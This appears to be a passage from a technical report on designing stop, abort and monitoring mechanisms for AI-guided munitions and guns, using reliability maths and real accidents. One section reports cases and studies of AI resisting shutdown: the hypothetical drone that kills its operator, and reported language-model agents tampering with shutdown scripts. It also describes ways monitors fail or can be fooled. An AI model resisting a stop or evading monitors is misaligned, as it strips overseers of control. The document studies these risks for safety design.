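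These figures assume one check per attack. If the detector checks the picture once a second during a 30-second dive, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal dive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Successive pictures look alike, so the true figure is between 5% and 79%. The developer can filter out brief glitches by requiring three alarms in a row. This delays the stop by 2 seconds and doesn't prevent false alarms from a harmless oddity, such as an unusual paint scheme, that stays in view throughout.

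### What an alarm should do

With one check per attack, 40 munitions would produce about two false alarms per operation and one real alarm about every 26 operations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the alarm triggers.

If the alarm aborts the attack, there are about 53 needless aborts for every justified one. Aborting is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 53 times as bad as a needless abort. If only one in five abnormal inputs would have led to a wrong attack, and the rest to a correct one, the ratio rises to about 267 needless aborts for each wrong attack prevented. Many people would accept even that to save a tractor driver's life, since the munition survives an abort and an operator can later permit another attempt. On the ship's gun, aborting at every alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would let through one missile in 20, so the alarm should only alert the crew.

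An enemy can exploit the abort by making its tanks look strange. A few coloured sheets might protect a tank better than camouflage netting. The developer can remove this weakness only by letting the munition attack things it doesn't recognise.

Asking a human avoids most of the needless aborts, and two questions per operation are few enough to answer. But the operator would dismiss about 53 false alarms before the first real one, which would make them more likely to dismiss that one too. The operator also can't answer while the link is down, so the munition should treat silence as a refusal. It should disable the firing circuit and pull away before asking whether the attack may go ahead.

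An alarm that destroys the weapon is hard to justify. False alarms would destroy two working munitions per operation, each explosion could kill someone below, and nobody could undo the mistake. An enemy who learned what sets off the alarm could destroy munitions without firing a shot. Self-destruction should depend on a trigger that is harder to set off by accident, such as the end-of-flight timer.

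### Whether a learned monitor shares the classifier's weakness

A learned monitor may fail in the same conditions as the classifier it watches, because it is another neural network trained on much the same data. Dario and colleagues found evidence for this when they added strong random noise to their runway pictures. The detector made errors on 82% of the noisy pictures, and the monitor that reads the detector's internal values caught only about 6% of those errors because the noise had distorted those values. On undisturbed pictures, this monitor had been the most efficient of the three.

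The simple check of brightness and similar properties caught all the errors, but only by rejecting every picture. That may be the right response when a camera produces mostly noise. However, the check also rejected nearly all the pictures at the lowest noise level, where the detector still handled 68% of them correctly. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

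The objection holds for monitors that depend on the classifier's own internal values, but it is weaker against monitors that measure something else. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with software faults, which appear in every identical copy of a program. According to *GURU* (2026), their established defence is to use systems of different design. Zimmermann and colleagues took a step in that direction by comparing the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network. If the two descriptions of a picture don't match, the monitor raises an alarm. They also chose a measure of similarity under which two random descriptions almost never match, so a monitor that receives nonsense should normally raise an alarm.

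The two networks still aren't independent. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that an attacker could craft a picture that fools both, and the second network needs computing power that a small munition may not have. A light sensor or a laser rangefinder is cheaper and doesn't share the classifier's training. A developer who uses a learned monitor should test it on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, because a monitor can do well on average and still fail on those.

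## Choosing where to place the stop

When an operator or a monitor detects an error, a stop signal still has to reach a part of the weapon that can prevent the attack. The designer has to choose where to put that part in the chain from camera to warhead, where to put the buttons that trigger it, and who may press them.

### From the camera to the firing circuit

In the invented munition, the camera feeds a learned classifier, a flight program steers the dive, and a firing circuit sends the electric pulse that sets off the detonator. A stop can block errors that arise before its own position in this chain, but a fault further along bypasses it. Suppose that in 10,000 attempted attacks the classifier picks the wrong target 100 times, the flight program wrongly orders a detonation 5 times, and the firing circuit fires by itself 0.01 times:

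| Where the stop acts | Errors it can block | Errors that bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the classifier, as an extra answer meaning "do not attack" | None reliably, because the classifier would have to notice its own mistake | Up to 105.01 |
| In separate software between the classifier and the flight program | 100 | 5.01 |
| In hardware, on the firing circuit | 105 | 0.01 |

A switch in the firing circuit doesn't distinguish a tractor from a tank, so an operator, a monitor or a timer has to trigger it. Once triggered, it blocks a shot caused by any error earlier in the chain, including errors that nobody foresaw.

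Fuze engineers reach the same conclusion by calculation. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, explains how the US Army treats software in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures. If an accident requires both A and B to fail, and they fail independently, their probabilities multiply. If either failure is enough, the total is higher:

$$P(A\ \text{and}\ B)=P_A P_B,\qquad P(A\ \text{or}\ B)=P_A+P_B-P_A P_B$$

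The engineer may assume that the software always fails, so $P_A = 1$, as long as a reliable element stands between the software and the detonator. If that element is a hardware gate that fails once in a million times, the probability that both fail is 1 × 0.000001, or one in a million, and nobody has to analyse the software. If the stop is also software, the same assumption applies to it, and the probability is 1 × 1 = 1. This method suits learned classifiers because nobody knows their error rate on inputs unlike their training data.

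Using the gate as a stop is difficult because it has to open for every correct attack. MIL-STD-1316, the American fuze standard, mainly protects the people who handle and launch a munition. According to Redington, it allows a probability of accidental arming of 1 in a million before launch, 1 in 10,000 before the munition leaves its tube, and 1 in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away. After that the fuze may arm, so the gate can already be open when the munition dives at a tractor. To protect the tractor driver, the designer has to keep the gate closed until permission for this particular attack arrives. That permission has to come from an operator or from simple logic with its own sensors, because the gate would not protect the driver if the software that chose the target also opened it.

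The fuze standard contains useful rules for keeping the two apart. In Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, the then chairman of the Army's fuze safety board lists them:

- The munition's other processes must not control the safety features. Where developers can't separate them, the parts involved count as part of the fuze and must meet the same standard.
- At least two safety features must be independent of each other.
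- In fuzes without a movable barrier, at least two safety features must control at least three breaks in the path of the firing energy, using at least two separate logic devices.
- The fuze must drain its firing energy after a failure or at the end of its operating life.

Fuze guidelines from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, also recommend sending raw data from guidance sensors to the fuze's own logic, so that the fuze can determine independently whether a launch has taken place. A designer could connect the munition's light sensor to the firing circuit in the same way, so that darkness blocks an attack regardless of the classifier's output.

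The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that drones and other uncrewed systems have an abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path. It also advises against letting AI control the firing circuits, and recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving two different messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever controls it. A programme can deviate from these recommendations if it addresses the deviation in its reviews.

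Two medical radiation machines provide a rare comparison of the same software error with and without hardware protection. Between 1985 and 1987, the computer-controlled Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the software error behind two of the deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a circuit the manufacturer later proposed for the Therac-25, which measures the radiation and halts the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Because the circuit measures the output, it protects against many different faults, whatever their cause. A warhead has no equivalent of that first pulse, so its interlock has to act on what it can measure before detonation.

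A stop on the firing circuit blocks correct and wrong attacks alike, and it does nothing about the falling airframe. Designers therefore also need an ordinary abort in the flight software, with the hardware stop as a backup in case the software fails to execute the command.

### The Oerlikon accident of 2007

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. The case often comes up in debates about autonomous weapons. The defence minister told parliament that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When it resumed, it swung completely to the left and fired along the line.

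Accounts of the burst vary widely. They include an early press report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007); a report of the minister's speech, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007); and a later article, *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

| Source | Shots | Duration | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | Hundreds, until the magazines were empty | Not given | 11 |
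| Lekota | 15 to 20 | Under a second | 15 |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | 15 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 15 |

All four give nine deaths, and the official number of injured is 15. One-eighth of a second can't be right for 15 to 20 shots, because one barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute and would need about 1.6 to 2.2 seconds to fire them.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the army's board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on such a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out the software as the cause. The guns were in manual mode that day, in which the crew aims the barrel and then clamps it. Computerised limits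 on the barrel's movement apply only in electric mode.

Others doubted that this was the whole explanation. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have been missing its end-stops, which would have kept it from turning outside its permitted arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, also asked about the static pins that limit the firing area. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* says the army had by then completed its full report but not published it, so this part of the dispute remains open.

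A cut-off button within reach would probably not have saved the soldiers nearest the gun. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, hardly anyone could have understood what was happening and reached a button in time. The early press report describes an officer who tried to stop the gun and couldn't.

An automatic contact on the turning mechanism could have been fast enough. If the gun turned at 100 degrees a second and its permitted arc extended 10 degrees to either side, the contact would have cut the firing circuit after 0.1 seconds, 0.8 seconds before the gun pointed at its neighbour. The contact would have worked only if every way of firing, manual or electric, ran through it.

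A manual cut-off might still have helped before the burst. The accident happened when the gun resumed firing after a repair. A rule that kept the gun disabled until someone had checked its restraints could have prevented the accident if the check had included the broken part.

### Who can stop the weapon, and from where

The part that blocks the attack has to be on the weapon, but the button can be somewhere else. Tan and colleagues name the delay of the connection as a major influence on whether an override works, and on-site intervention avoids most of it. The delays below are invented:

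| Where the button is | Delay | What people there know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | None | What is happening next to it | Someone has to be there, and an enemy may get there too |
| At the operator's station | 1 second | What the video shows | Jamming, or an operator who is looking at another screen |
| At the unit's command post | 10 seconds | Reports from all operators and patrols | It may use the same transmitter as the operators |
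| At a higher headquarters | 2 minutes | The wider situation, such as a ceasefire | Too late for a single dive |

A stop button on the weapon is sensible for a sentry gun or a ship's gun. A button on a munition is useful only until launch. During the munition's dive, only the operator and perhaps the command post can act fast enough to stop it.

Headquarters can still limit an error that the whole fleet shares. Suppose the 40 munitions attack at even intervals over an hour, so that one dives every 90 seconds. If someone recognises the first wrong attack immediately and headquarters orders all munitions to stop, one or two more will attack during the 2-minute delay. With 15% of the remaining munitions out of contact, the order still stops about 32. The order should be a signal with only one meaning. In Hawley's account, an ambiguous spoken order from a command centre led to the launch that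 shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. The Department of Defense also wants operators to be able to abort an individual weapon that does not respond to a group command.

It usually makes sense to let many people stop a weapon and few restart it. A person who sees an error may be a patrol leader near the target, with no time to ask for permission. If *n* people watch independently and each notices a share *p* of the errors in time, the share that at least one of them notices is

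$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each person stops 60% of wrong attacks and 1% of correct ones. In 10,000 attacks, of which 100 are wrong, the numbers would be:

| People who can stop | Wrong attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99 |
| 3 | 94 | 294 |

The two additional people prevent about 34 more wrong attacks but also cause 195 needless aborts, or roughly 6 for each wrong attack prevented. Most commanders should accept that ratio for the munition over farmland. On a ship under missile attack, those aborts might let 195 more missiles through, so only the crew members who can see the air picture should have the button.

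Giving several people a stop helps less if they all watch the same video, because they are likely to make the same mistake. Each may also wait for someone else to act. A unit can reduce this waiting by making one person responsible for watching and by telling the others that they may stop the weapon without asking.

Restarting requires more information than stopping, because whoever lifts a stop has to know why someone triggered it and whether other munitions have the same fault. One named officer should decide when to lift a stop, and should not be able to overrule one just because the unit is short of munitions.

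The Department of Defense recommends that several people be able to cease fire during tests and training. It also recommends that a weapon obey only one authorised controller at a time. A designer can satisfy both recommendations by making the weapon accept steering and attack commands from one station but stop commands from several. During a handover, the first operator should keep control until the second confirms that they have everything they need, and the weapon should accept a stop command from either operator throughout.

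### When the link fails

A remote button is useless when the link is down, so the designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does then. The Department of Defense recommends that it go to a predetermined state that is safe, or at least of acceptable risk, while it tries to restore contact. For the munition, there are four main options:

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming doesn't protect the target | Nobody can abort a wrong attack |
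| Loiter until contact returns | The mission can resume | The battery runs down and the enemy has time to shoot |
| Return to a chosen place | The unit may recover the munition | A live warhead flies towards friendly troops, and its route may reveal where they are |
| Disarm | The warhead can't kill the wrong person | The enemy can disable the munition by jamming it, and the airframe still comes down somewhere |

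The options work better in combination. A munition that loses contact while searching could disarm, circle for a few minutes, and then fly to an empty field that the unit picked before launch. The Department of Defense advises planning several such places, because the battery may not last for the trip home. The munition also has to be able to find the field without satellite navigation, because the enemy may be jamming that too.

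A munition that loses contact during its dive has fewer options. Suppose the dive lasts 30 seconds, and the munition waits 3 seconds before it treats silence as a lost link, then needs 4 seconds to turn away. It can't turn away if contact breaks off in the last 7 seconds. If the break comes at a random moment in the dive, the munition can still turn away in 77% of cases and disarm in about 90%.

Breaks are more likely near the end, because the munition descends behind hills, buildings and eventually the horizon. Over flat ground, a radio link reaches about

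$$d\approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

kilometres, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Take an antenna 4 m high and a dive that starts 500 m up. At a distance of 30 km, the munition drops below the horizon less than 2 seconds before impact, too late to affect an attempt to turn it away. At 60 km, it does so more than 9 seconds before impact, and the time to notice an error and decide shrinks from 25 seconds to under 20. A relay drone at greater height can restore the link, but the enemy can shoot it down.

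Jamming in Ukraine has made this the normal situation for many drones. In a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. By mid-2026, CSIS described AI-based target recognition as routine on drones in Ukraine.

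Developers put guidance on board so that the drone can finish an attack after it loses its link to the operator, but a remote abort can't reach it without that link. Programming the drone to disarm whenever it loses the link would give up much of the improvement that Bondar describes, so armies under heavy jamming are unlikely to accept it.

A compromise is to let the drone continue only against a target that an operator approved while the link still worked. The operator can no longer react if a civilian car drives up in the last seconds, but the drone doesn't choose a new target. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by unrolling an optical fibre behind them. A stop command can reach the drone until the fibre breaks, but the fibre limits the drone's range.

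### Protecting the stop from the enemy

An enemy who can trigger a remote stop could stop the whole fleet. The Department of Defense therefore wants uncrewed systems to obey only valid commands from an authorised source. A weapon that receives any other command should ignore it, alert the operator and carry out a response chosen in advance. Its guide also suggests limiting how long a safety-related command remains valid, and giving each weapon its own identifier so that a command doesn't reach the wrong one.

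Authentication can also reject a genuine stop. If it wrongly rejects 1 in 200, the share of aborts that fail because of jamming or rejection rises from 15% to 15.4%. That small increase is worth accepting to keep the enemy from sending false stops. A mistake in preparation, such as loading an outdated code into all 40 munitions, is a greater danger. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had made a similar mistake by not loading one of its codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The munition should be unable to launch until it has accepted a test command from every station authorized to stop it.

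The more harm a false command can do, the stricter the checks on it should be. A forged restart could kill someone, so restarting needs the strictest check. A forged stop over farmland usually wastes only a munition, but one that stops a ship's gun could get the crew killed. The designer can also limit the damage by making the effect of the widely available button reversible. For example, a patrol leader's radio should be able to make the munitions hold their attacks, but not make them self-destruct, because the enemy may capture the radio.

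The Department of Defense recommends that a weapon detect tampering with its critical parts and be able to abort. But a sentry gun near a village still needs a cut-off that guards can reach without searching for a key. The designer can place the cut-off on the guards' side of the fence and have it sound an alarm when someone uses it.

### Whether a learned weapon might resist

Some researchers worry that a weapon could interfere with its own stop. Colijn and Podar write that AI can resist shutdown if it treats the command as an obstacle to its mission. They give the hypothetical example of a unit that has orders to "defend at all costs" and ignores a recall. They report no test in which a weapon behaved that way.

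The best-known example was also invented. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator vetoed some attacks, the drone supposedly killed the operator, and later destroyed the tower that relayed the vetoes. Within days Hamilton told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

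The thought experiment describes a real problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Riedl and Harrison (2017) explain in *Enter the Matrix* how it could arise. If a stop cuts off reward, and the agent happens to do something that makes a stop less likely, it collects more reward and learns to repeat that action, even if it doesn't know what a stop button is.

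Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied how to prevent this in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek them. One method that can meet this condition is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* of how much future reward each action *a* in each situation *s* will bring. After every step, it updates the estimate:

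$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new situation, α the learning rate, and γ a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum means that Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if an operator forces a different one. Suppose the best next action is worth 10 points, but an operator forces one worth 2. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning still credits the previous step with 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken and credits only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid situations in which operators intervene, unless developers modify it.

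The guarantee holds only if the interruption replaces the agent's actions without changing the reward, and the agent still gets enough chances to try everything uninterrupted. The proof covers only what the agent learns in the long run, so it doesn't rule out bad behaviour before then. Riedl and Harrison add that one parameter has to change slowly enough, on a schedule that developers can find only by experiment.

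Most learned components in today's weapons don't meet the conditions for resisting a stop. A component can resist only if its training rewarded something that a stop prevents and it can take some action that affects the stop. An image classifier receives a picture and returns scores, and its training rewarded correct labels, not the destruction of vehicles. A classifier can still defeat a stop by accident, for instance if a monitor relies on its wrong labels, but better separation of the stop from the classifier solves that.

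The worry applies more to a learned planner, which is software that chooses routes, targets and tactics to achieve a goal, but much depends on how it was trained. Riedl and Harrison trained a simple agent in a small grid world for 10,000 trials without interruptions, and it earned 9,967 points per trial. When a simulated human then began to use the stop button, the agent's score fell to 5,655. It didn't disable the button, although it could have, because it had never learned that doing so would raise its score. A developer who freezes a planner before release and never penalises it for being stopped in training should therefore face a smaller risk.

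That reassurance is weaker for planners built on large language models, which have general knowledge about goals and shutdown from their training texts. Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language-model agents interfered with a shutdown script to finish their tasks, in some runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. These results make it unwise to let such a planner handle stop commands, although they come from computer tasks in a test environment and don't show how a weapon would behave. If the stop command goes straight to a hardware gate on the firing circuit, and the planner can't control that gate, the planner can't keep the warhead armed to pursue its goals.

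## Choosing how many stops to fit

A weapon with only one stop is unprotected whenever that stop fails. More stops can provide backup, but each one can also trigger when nothing is wrong, and a single event can disable several at once. The designer therefore has to weigh how much protection another stop would add against its drawbacks.

### Failure on demand

A stop's failure on demand is the probability that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose one stop, which engineers call a channel, has a failure on demand of *q*.

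If either of two channels can stop a weapon, the stop fails only when both channels fail. If each channel fails independently with probability $q$, the stop fails with probability $q^2$.

In two-out-of-three voting, the weapon stops when at least two of three channels call for it. The vote fails if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3=3q^2-2q^3$$

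The same reasoning works for spurious stops, which occur when nothing is wrong. If each channel triggers needlessly with probability *s*, at least one of *n* channels does so with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. A vote triggers needlessly only if two channels err together, so its formula is the one above with *s* in place of *q*. For *q* = 1% and *s* = 0.5% per mission, the results are:

| Arrangement | Fails when needed | Triggers needlessly |
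|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.5% |
| Two channels, either suffices | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Three channels, any one suffices | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0075% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2.0% | 0.0025% |

Voting does well in both columns, but it only makes sense for channels that check the same condition. Three light sensors can vote on whether it is too dark to attack, but an operator, a timer and a monitor should not vote together, because the timer and the monitor could outvote an operator who has seen a tractor.

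The formulas need a correction for munitions in storage, where a stop can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults appear at a rate of 2% a year and technicians test once a year, the average probability of failure on demand is half of that, or 1%. Two channels tested on the same day are both most likely to be broken just before the next test, so the probability that they fail together is higher than $q^2$. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses $\tfrac{4}{3}q^2$ for two channels and $4q^2$ for the vote. Testing the two channels six months apart lowers the two-channel figure to $\tfrac{5}{6}q^2$.

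### Failures that stops share

All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Real channels also have common-cause failures, where a single cause disables several of them, such as a bad batch of batteries or a software fault in every copy. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), these failures usually dominate in systems with redundant hardware.

The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes all channels at once, and that the rest are independent. The probability that all *n* channels fail is then approximately

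$$Q_n=\beta q+\big((1-\beta)q\big)^n$$

With *q* = 1% and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.1% and the independent part of each channel is 0.9%. The probability that two channels fail together is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is about 11 times the 0.01% for fully independent channels. A third identical channel lowers the probability only to 0.1001%, because it does not reduce the shared part.

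The model is too pessimistic about the third channel, since some shared causes disable two channels and spare another. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, a NASA presentation, used separate fractions for each number of channels, taken from nuclear industry data. The example was a spacecraft's data line with an assumed failure probability of 1 in 1,000:

| Lines, any one of which suffices | All fail, with shared causes | All fail, if independent |
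|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 24,300 | 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 1 in 39,700 | 1 in a trillion |
| 8 | 1 in 233,200 | 1 in 10²⁴ |

The second line removes 93% of the failures. The third removes 41% of the rest, much more than the beta-factor model predicts but only 2.9% of the original number. Harden concludes that lines beyond the fourth add little benefit for their weight and cost.

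Duplicating software reduces the chance of failure even less than duplicating hardware does. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimates β for parts of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system at 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. By those figures, a second copy cuts a 1% failure probability to about 0.05% for hardware but only to 0.43% for software. The estimates are structured judgements, made by grading eight aspects of the design, such as separation and testing, and adding up points. They are not based on counts of observed failures. Nearly four fifths of the software's points came from poor grades for diversity and separation, both of which a designer can improve.

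Different designs therefore help more than copies of one design, though they can still share mistakes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) presents data from a 1986 experiment with different programs for detecting missiles. Using two programs instead of one made failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, using both makes failures 1,000 times rarer. The average is also a poor guide to any particular pair, because two programs may contain the same error.

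*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends that redundant versions of a learned component use different models and training data and come from different development teams. Even such versions can share errors, so a stop that works on another principle, such as a light sensor or an operator, adds more protection than another learned version. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020) describes a nuclear reactor with at least four diverse ways to shut it down. A munition that a soldier carries may not have room for that many.

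### Two different stops on the munition

The invented munition's radio link is up 85% of the time, and when it is up, an operator watching one munition aborts in time in about 90% of cases. The remote abort therefore fails in 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 23.5% of wrong attacks. Suppose the munition also has an on-board monitor that misses 30% of wrong attacks. If the two fail independently, both fail in 0.235 × 0.30, or about 7%, of wrong attacks.

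They may not be independent. The abort's 23.5% consists of 15% from jamming and 8.5% from an operator who is too late. Jamming doesn't affect the monitor, but dusk or good camouflage can mislead both the operator and the monitor. The result depends on how far their failures coincide:

| How the failures coincide | Both stops fail | Operations per wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, beyond chance | 7% | 35 |
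| The monitor misses every error that the operator catches too late | 13% | 19 |
| The monitor misses every error that the abort fails to stop | 23.5% | 11 |

The last column assumes 40 attempted attacks per operation, of which 1% are aimed at the wrong target. Without any stop, that would mean one wrong attack every two or three operations. The middle row seems a sensible planning figure until tests provide a better one. The bottom row could apply if an enemy jams the link and uses decoys at the same time, in which case the monitor adds nothing.

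A developer could also collect the errors that operators tend to overlook and design the monitor to catch them. This could push the figure below the 7% expected by chance without making the monitor more accurate overall.

Adding a second copy of the monitor, fed by the same camera, would leave the 7% unchanged, because both copies would produce the same output from the same picture. Suppose instead that a laser that blocks attacks on short vehicles were added, and that it missed half of all wrong attacks. It would be a worse stop than the monitor, but it would halve the 7% to 3.5% if its misses were independent of those of the other stops.

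### One command for all 40

These figures are for a single munition. When a blind spot in the shared classifier makes all 40 attacks wrong, a monitor that misses the error in one munition will probably miss it in the others too. Even with a separate operator for each munition, about 9 of the 40 attacks would then go ahead, and a real unit would have far fewer operators.

The munitions therefore need one command that stops them all, however many stops each carries. If an operator recognises the first wrong attack and immediately sends the command to the other 39, about 6 of them will be out of contact. Those 6 will stop as soon as contact returns, provided the transmitter keeps repeating the command.

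For a munition that never regains contact, the developer can make the permission to attack expire after, say, 10 minutes unless the operator's station renews it. The munition loses contact for 9 minutes of its hour in the air, so a permission renewed just before an interruption would last until contact returned, even if all 9 minutes came at once. A munition that stays cut off could attack for at most 10 minutes after a command to stop. An enemy who jams for longer than 10 minutes would stop the fleet from attacking, so the unit has to choose an expiry period that suits the jamming it expects.

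The fleet command can trigger needlessly. If this happens in 0.5% of operations, it stops 0.2 munitions per operation on average, the same as if each of the 40 munitions had its own stop that triggered needlessly at that rate. But the fleet command stops all 40 together, perhaps during an enemy attack. It should therefore return the munitions to human approval, which an operator can reverse, rather than destroy them.

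### The price of each extra stop

Each new stop has fewer wrong attacks left to prevent, while its spurious stops don't become rarer. In 10,000 attempted attacks, of which 100 are wrong, the stops on the munition would perform as follows if they failed independently and each triggered needlessly in 0.5% of missions:

| Stop added | Further wrong attacks prevented | Needless stops added | Needless stops per wrong attack prevented |
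|---|---|---|---|
| Remote abort | 76.5 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Monitor | 16.5 | 50 | 3 |
| Laser check | 3.5 | 50 | 14 |
| Another stop that misses half | 1.8 | 50 | 28 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is optimistic for a learned monitor. At 5%, the monitor would cause about 30 needless stops for each wrong attack it prevents. Industrial safety engineers also count both missed and needless stops. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2009), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives methods for calculating how often a safety system is unavailable and how much production is lost to needless stops.

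Spurious stops have destroyed working rockets. In May 2017, ground equipment briefly lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron four minutes into its flight, and safety officials terminated the flight, as their procedures required. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) reports that a contractor's telemetry equipment was misconfigured. According to SpaceNews, Rocket Lab's own equipment was receiving data that showed the rocket on course. A rule requiring both sets of equipment to lose contact before termination would probably have saved the flight.

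In a more recent case, on March 5, 2026, the autonomous safety system of a Japanese Kairos rocket ended its flight after about 69 seconds without any human triggering it. Payload's *Space One Rocket Fails Third Consecutive Flight* reports that all five payloads were lost. Space One concluded that static electricity on the rocket had probably caused electrical noise, which briefly interrupted communication inside the safety system, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) also points to a possible flaw in a reset function. Voting is a weaker remedy for this kind of fault, because the same noise can disturb several channels at once.

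Extra stops also need maintenance. If each stop has a 2% chance of failing its check before launch, and the unit may launch only munitions whose stops all work, fitting one stop per munition grounds fewer than one munition in 40 on average, while fitting three grounds between two and three. Adding remote stops also gives an enemy trying to disable the weapon more stops to attack, and the enemy needs to trigger only one.

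Adding buttons can make an existing stop less reliable. Tan and colleagues warn that human supervision can make a system harder to control if designers don't allow for the added complexity. Suppose the operator of one munition needs 3 extra seconds to choose among several buttons. The operator then has 15 seconds to notice an error instead of 18, and the share of errors noticed too late rises from about 10% to 15%. As a result, the remote abort fails in about 28% of cases instead of 23.5%. Additional stops should therefore work without the operator or share a button with an existing stop.

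### When a needless stop kills defenders

Military users object that such calculations treat a needless stop as a wasted munition, when it can cost the lives of the people whom the weapon protects. The objection is strong for a ship's gun. Suppose, to keep the comparison simple, that its stops perform like those in the last table. Each needless stop lets one missile past the gun, one in ten of those missiles hits the ship, and each hit kills 20 sailors. Each wrong attack shoots down a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. Per 10,000 engagements, the result would be:

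| Stop added | Airmen saved | Sailors lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 153 | 100 |
| Second | 33 | 100 |
| Third | 7 | 100 |

With these invented figures, the gun should have one such stop, because the second would cost more lives than it saves.

The second stop would be worth having if the designer made needless stops rare enough. With two-out-of-three voting, and with 10% of spurious triggers shared between channels, a stop would trigger needlessly in about 0.056% of engagements instead of 0.5%, and the 100 deaths would fall to about 11. An order to hold fire that the crew can lift in under a second would also reduce the losses, provided the missile is still far enough away.

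The objection is weaker for the munition over farmland. The laser check prevents 3.5 wrong attacks but causes 50 needless stops. If each wrong attack kills one tractor driver, the check saves lives overall unless more than about 7 in 100 of the spared tanks go on to kill a soldier. That seems unlikely for tanks far behind the front but quite possible for tanks about to overrun a position, and the commander might reasonably want fewer automatic stops in the second case. The calculation counts a soldier's life and a civilian's life equally, which not every commander or lawyer would accept.

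### The rule on test ranges

Test ranges have had to answer the same questions for rockets, missiles and drones that might fly towards a town. American ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025). The Swedish launch site Esrange follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

Under RCC 319, the developer must show with 95% confidence (one-sided) that a flight termination system's predicted reliability is at least 0.999. The best estimate of the failure rate must therefore be below 1 in 1,000 demands, to allow for uncertainty in the data. The ranges consider the requirement met if the developer follows the standard's rules on design, component testing and checks before flight. The reliability figure is thus a prediction, and measuring it directly would take thousands of trials.

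The standard determines the number of stops indirectly, by requiring that no single failure can prevent termination or cause a termination that creates an unacceptable danger. In practice this usually means two complete channels, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Designers mount the channels as far apart as possible, such as on opposite sides of the rocket, and in different orientations where they can, so that one shock is less likely to break both. But the standard also requires designers to keep the number of parts "to an absolute minimum".

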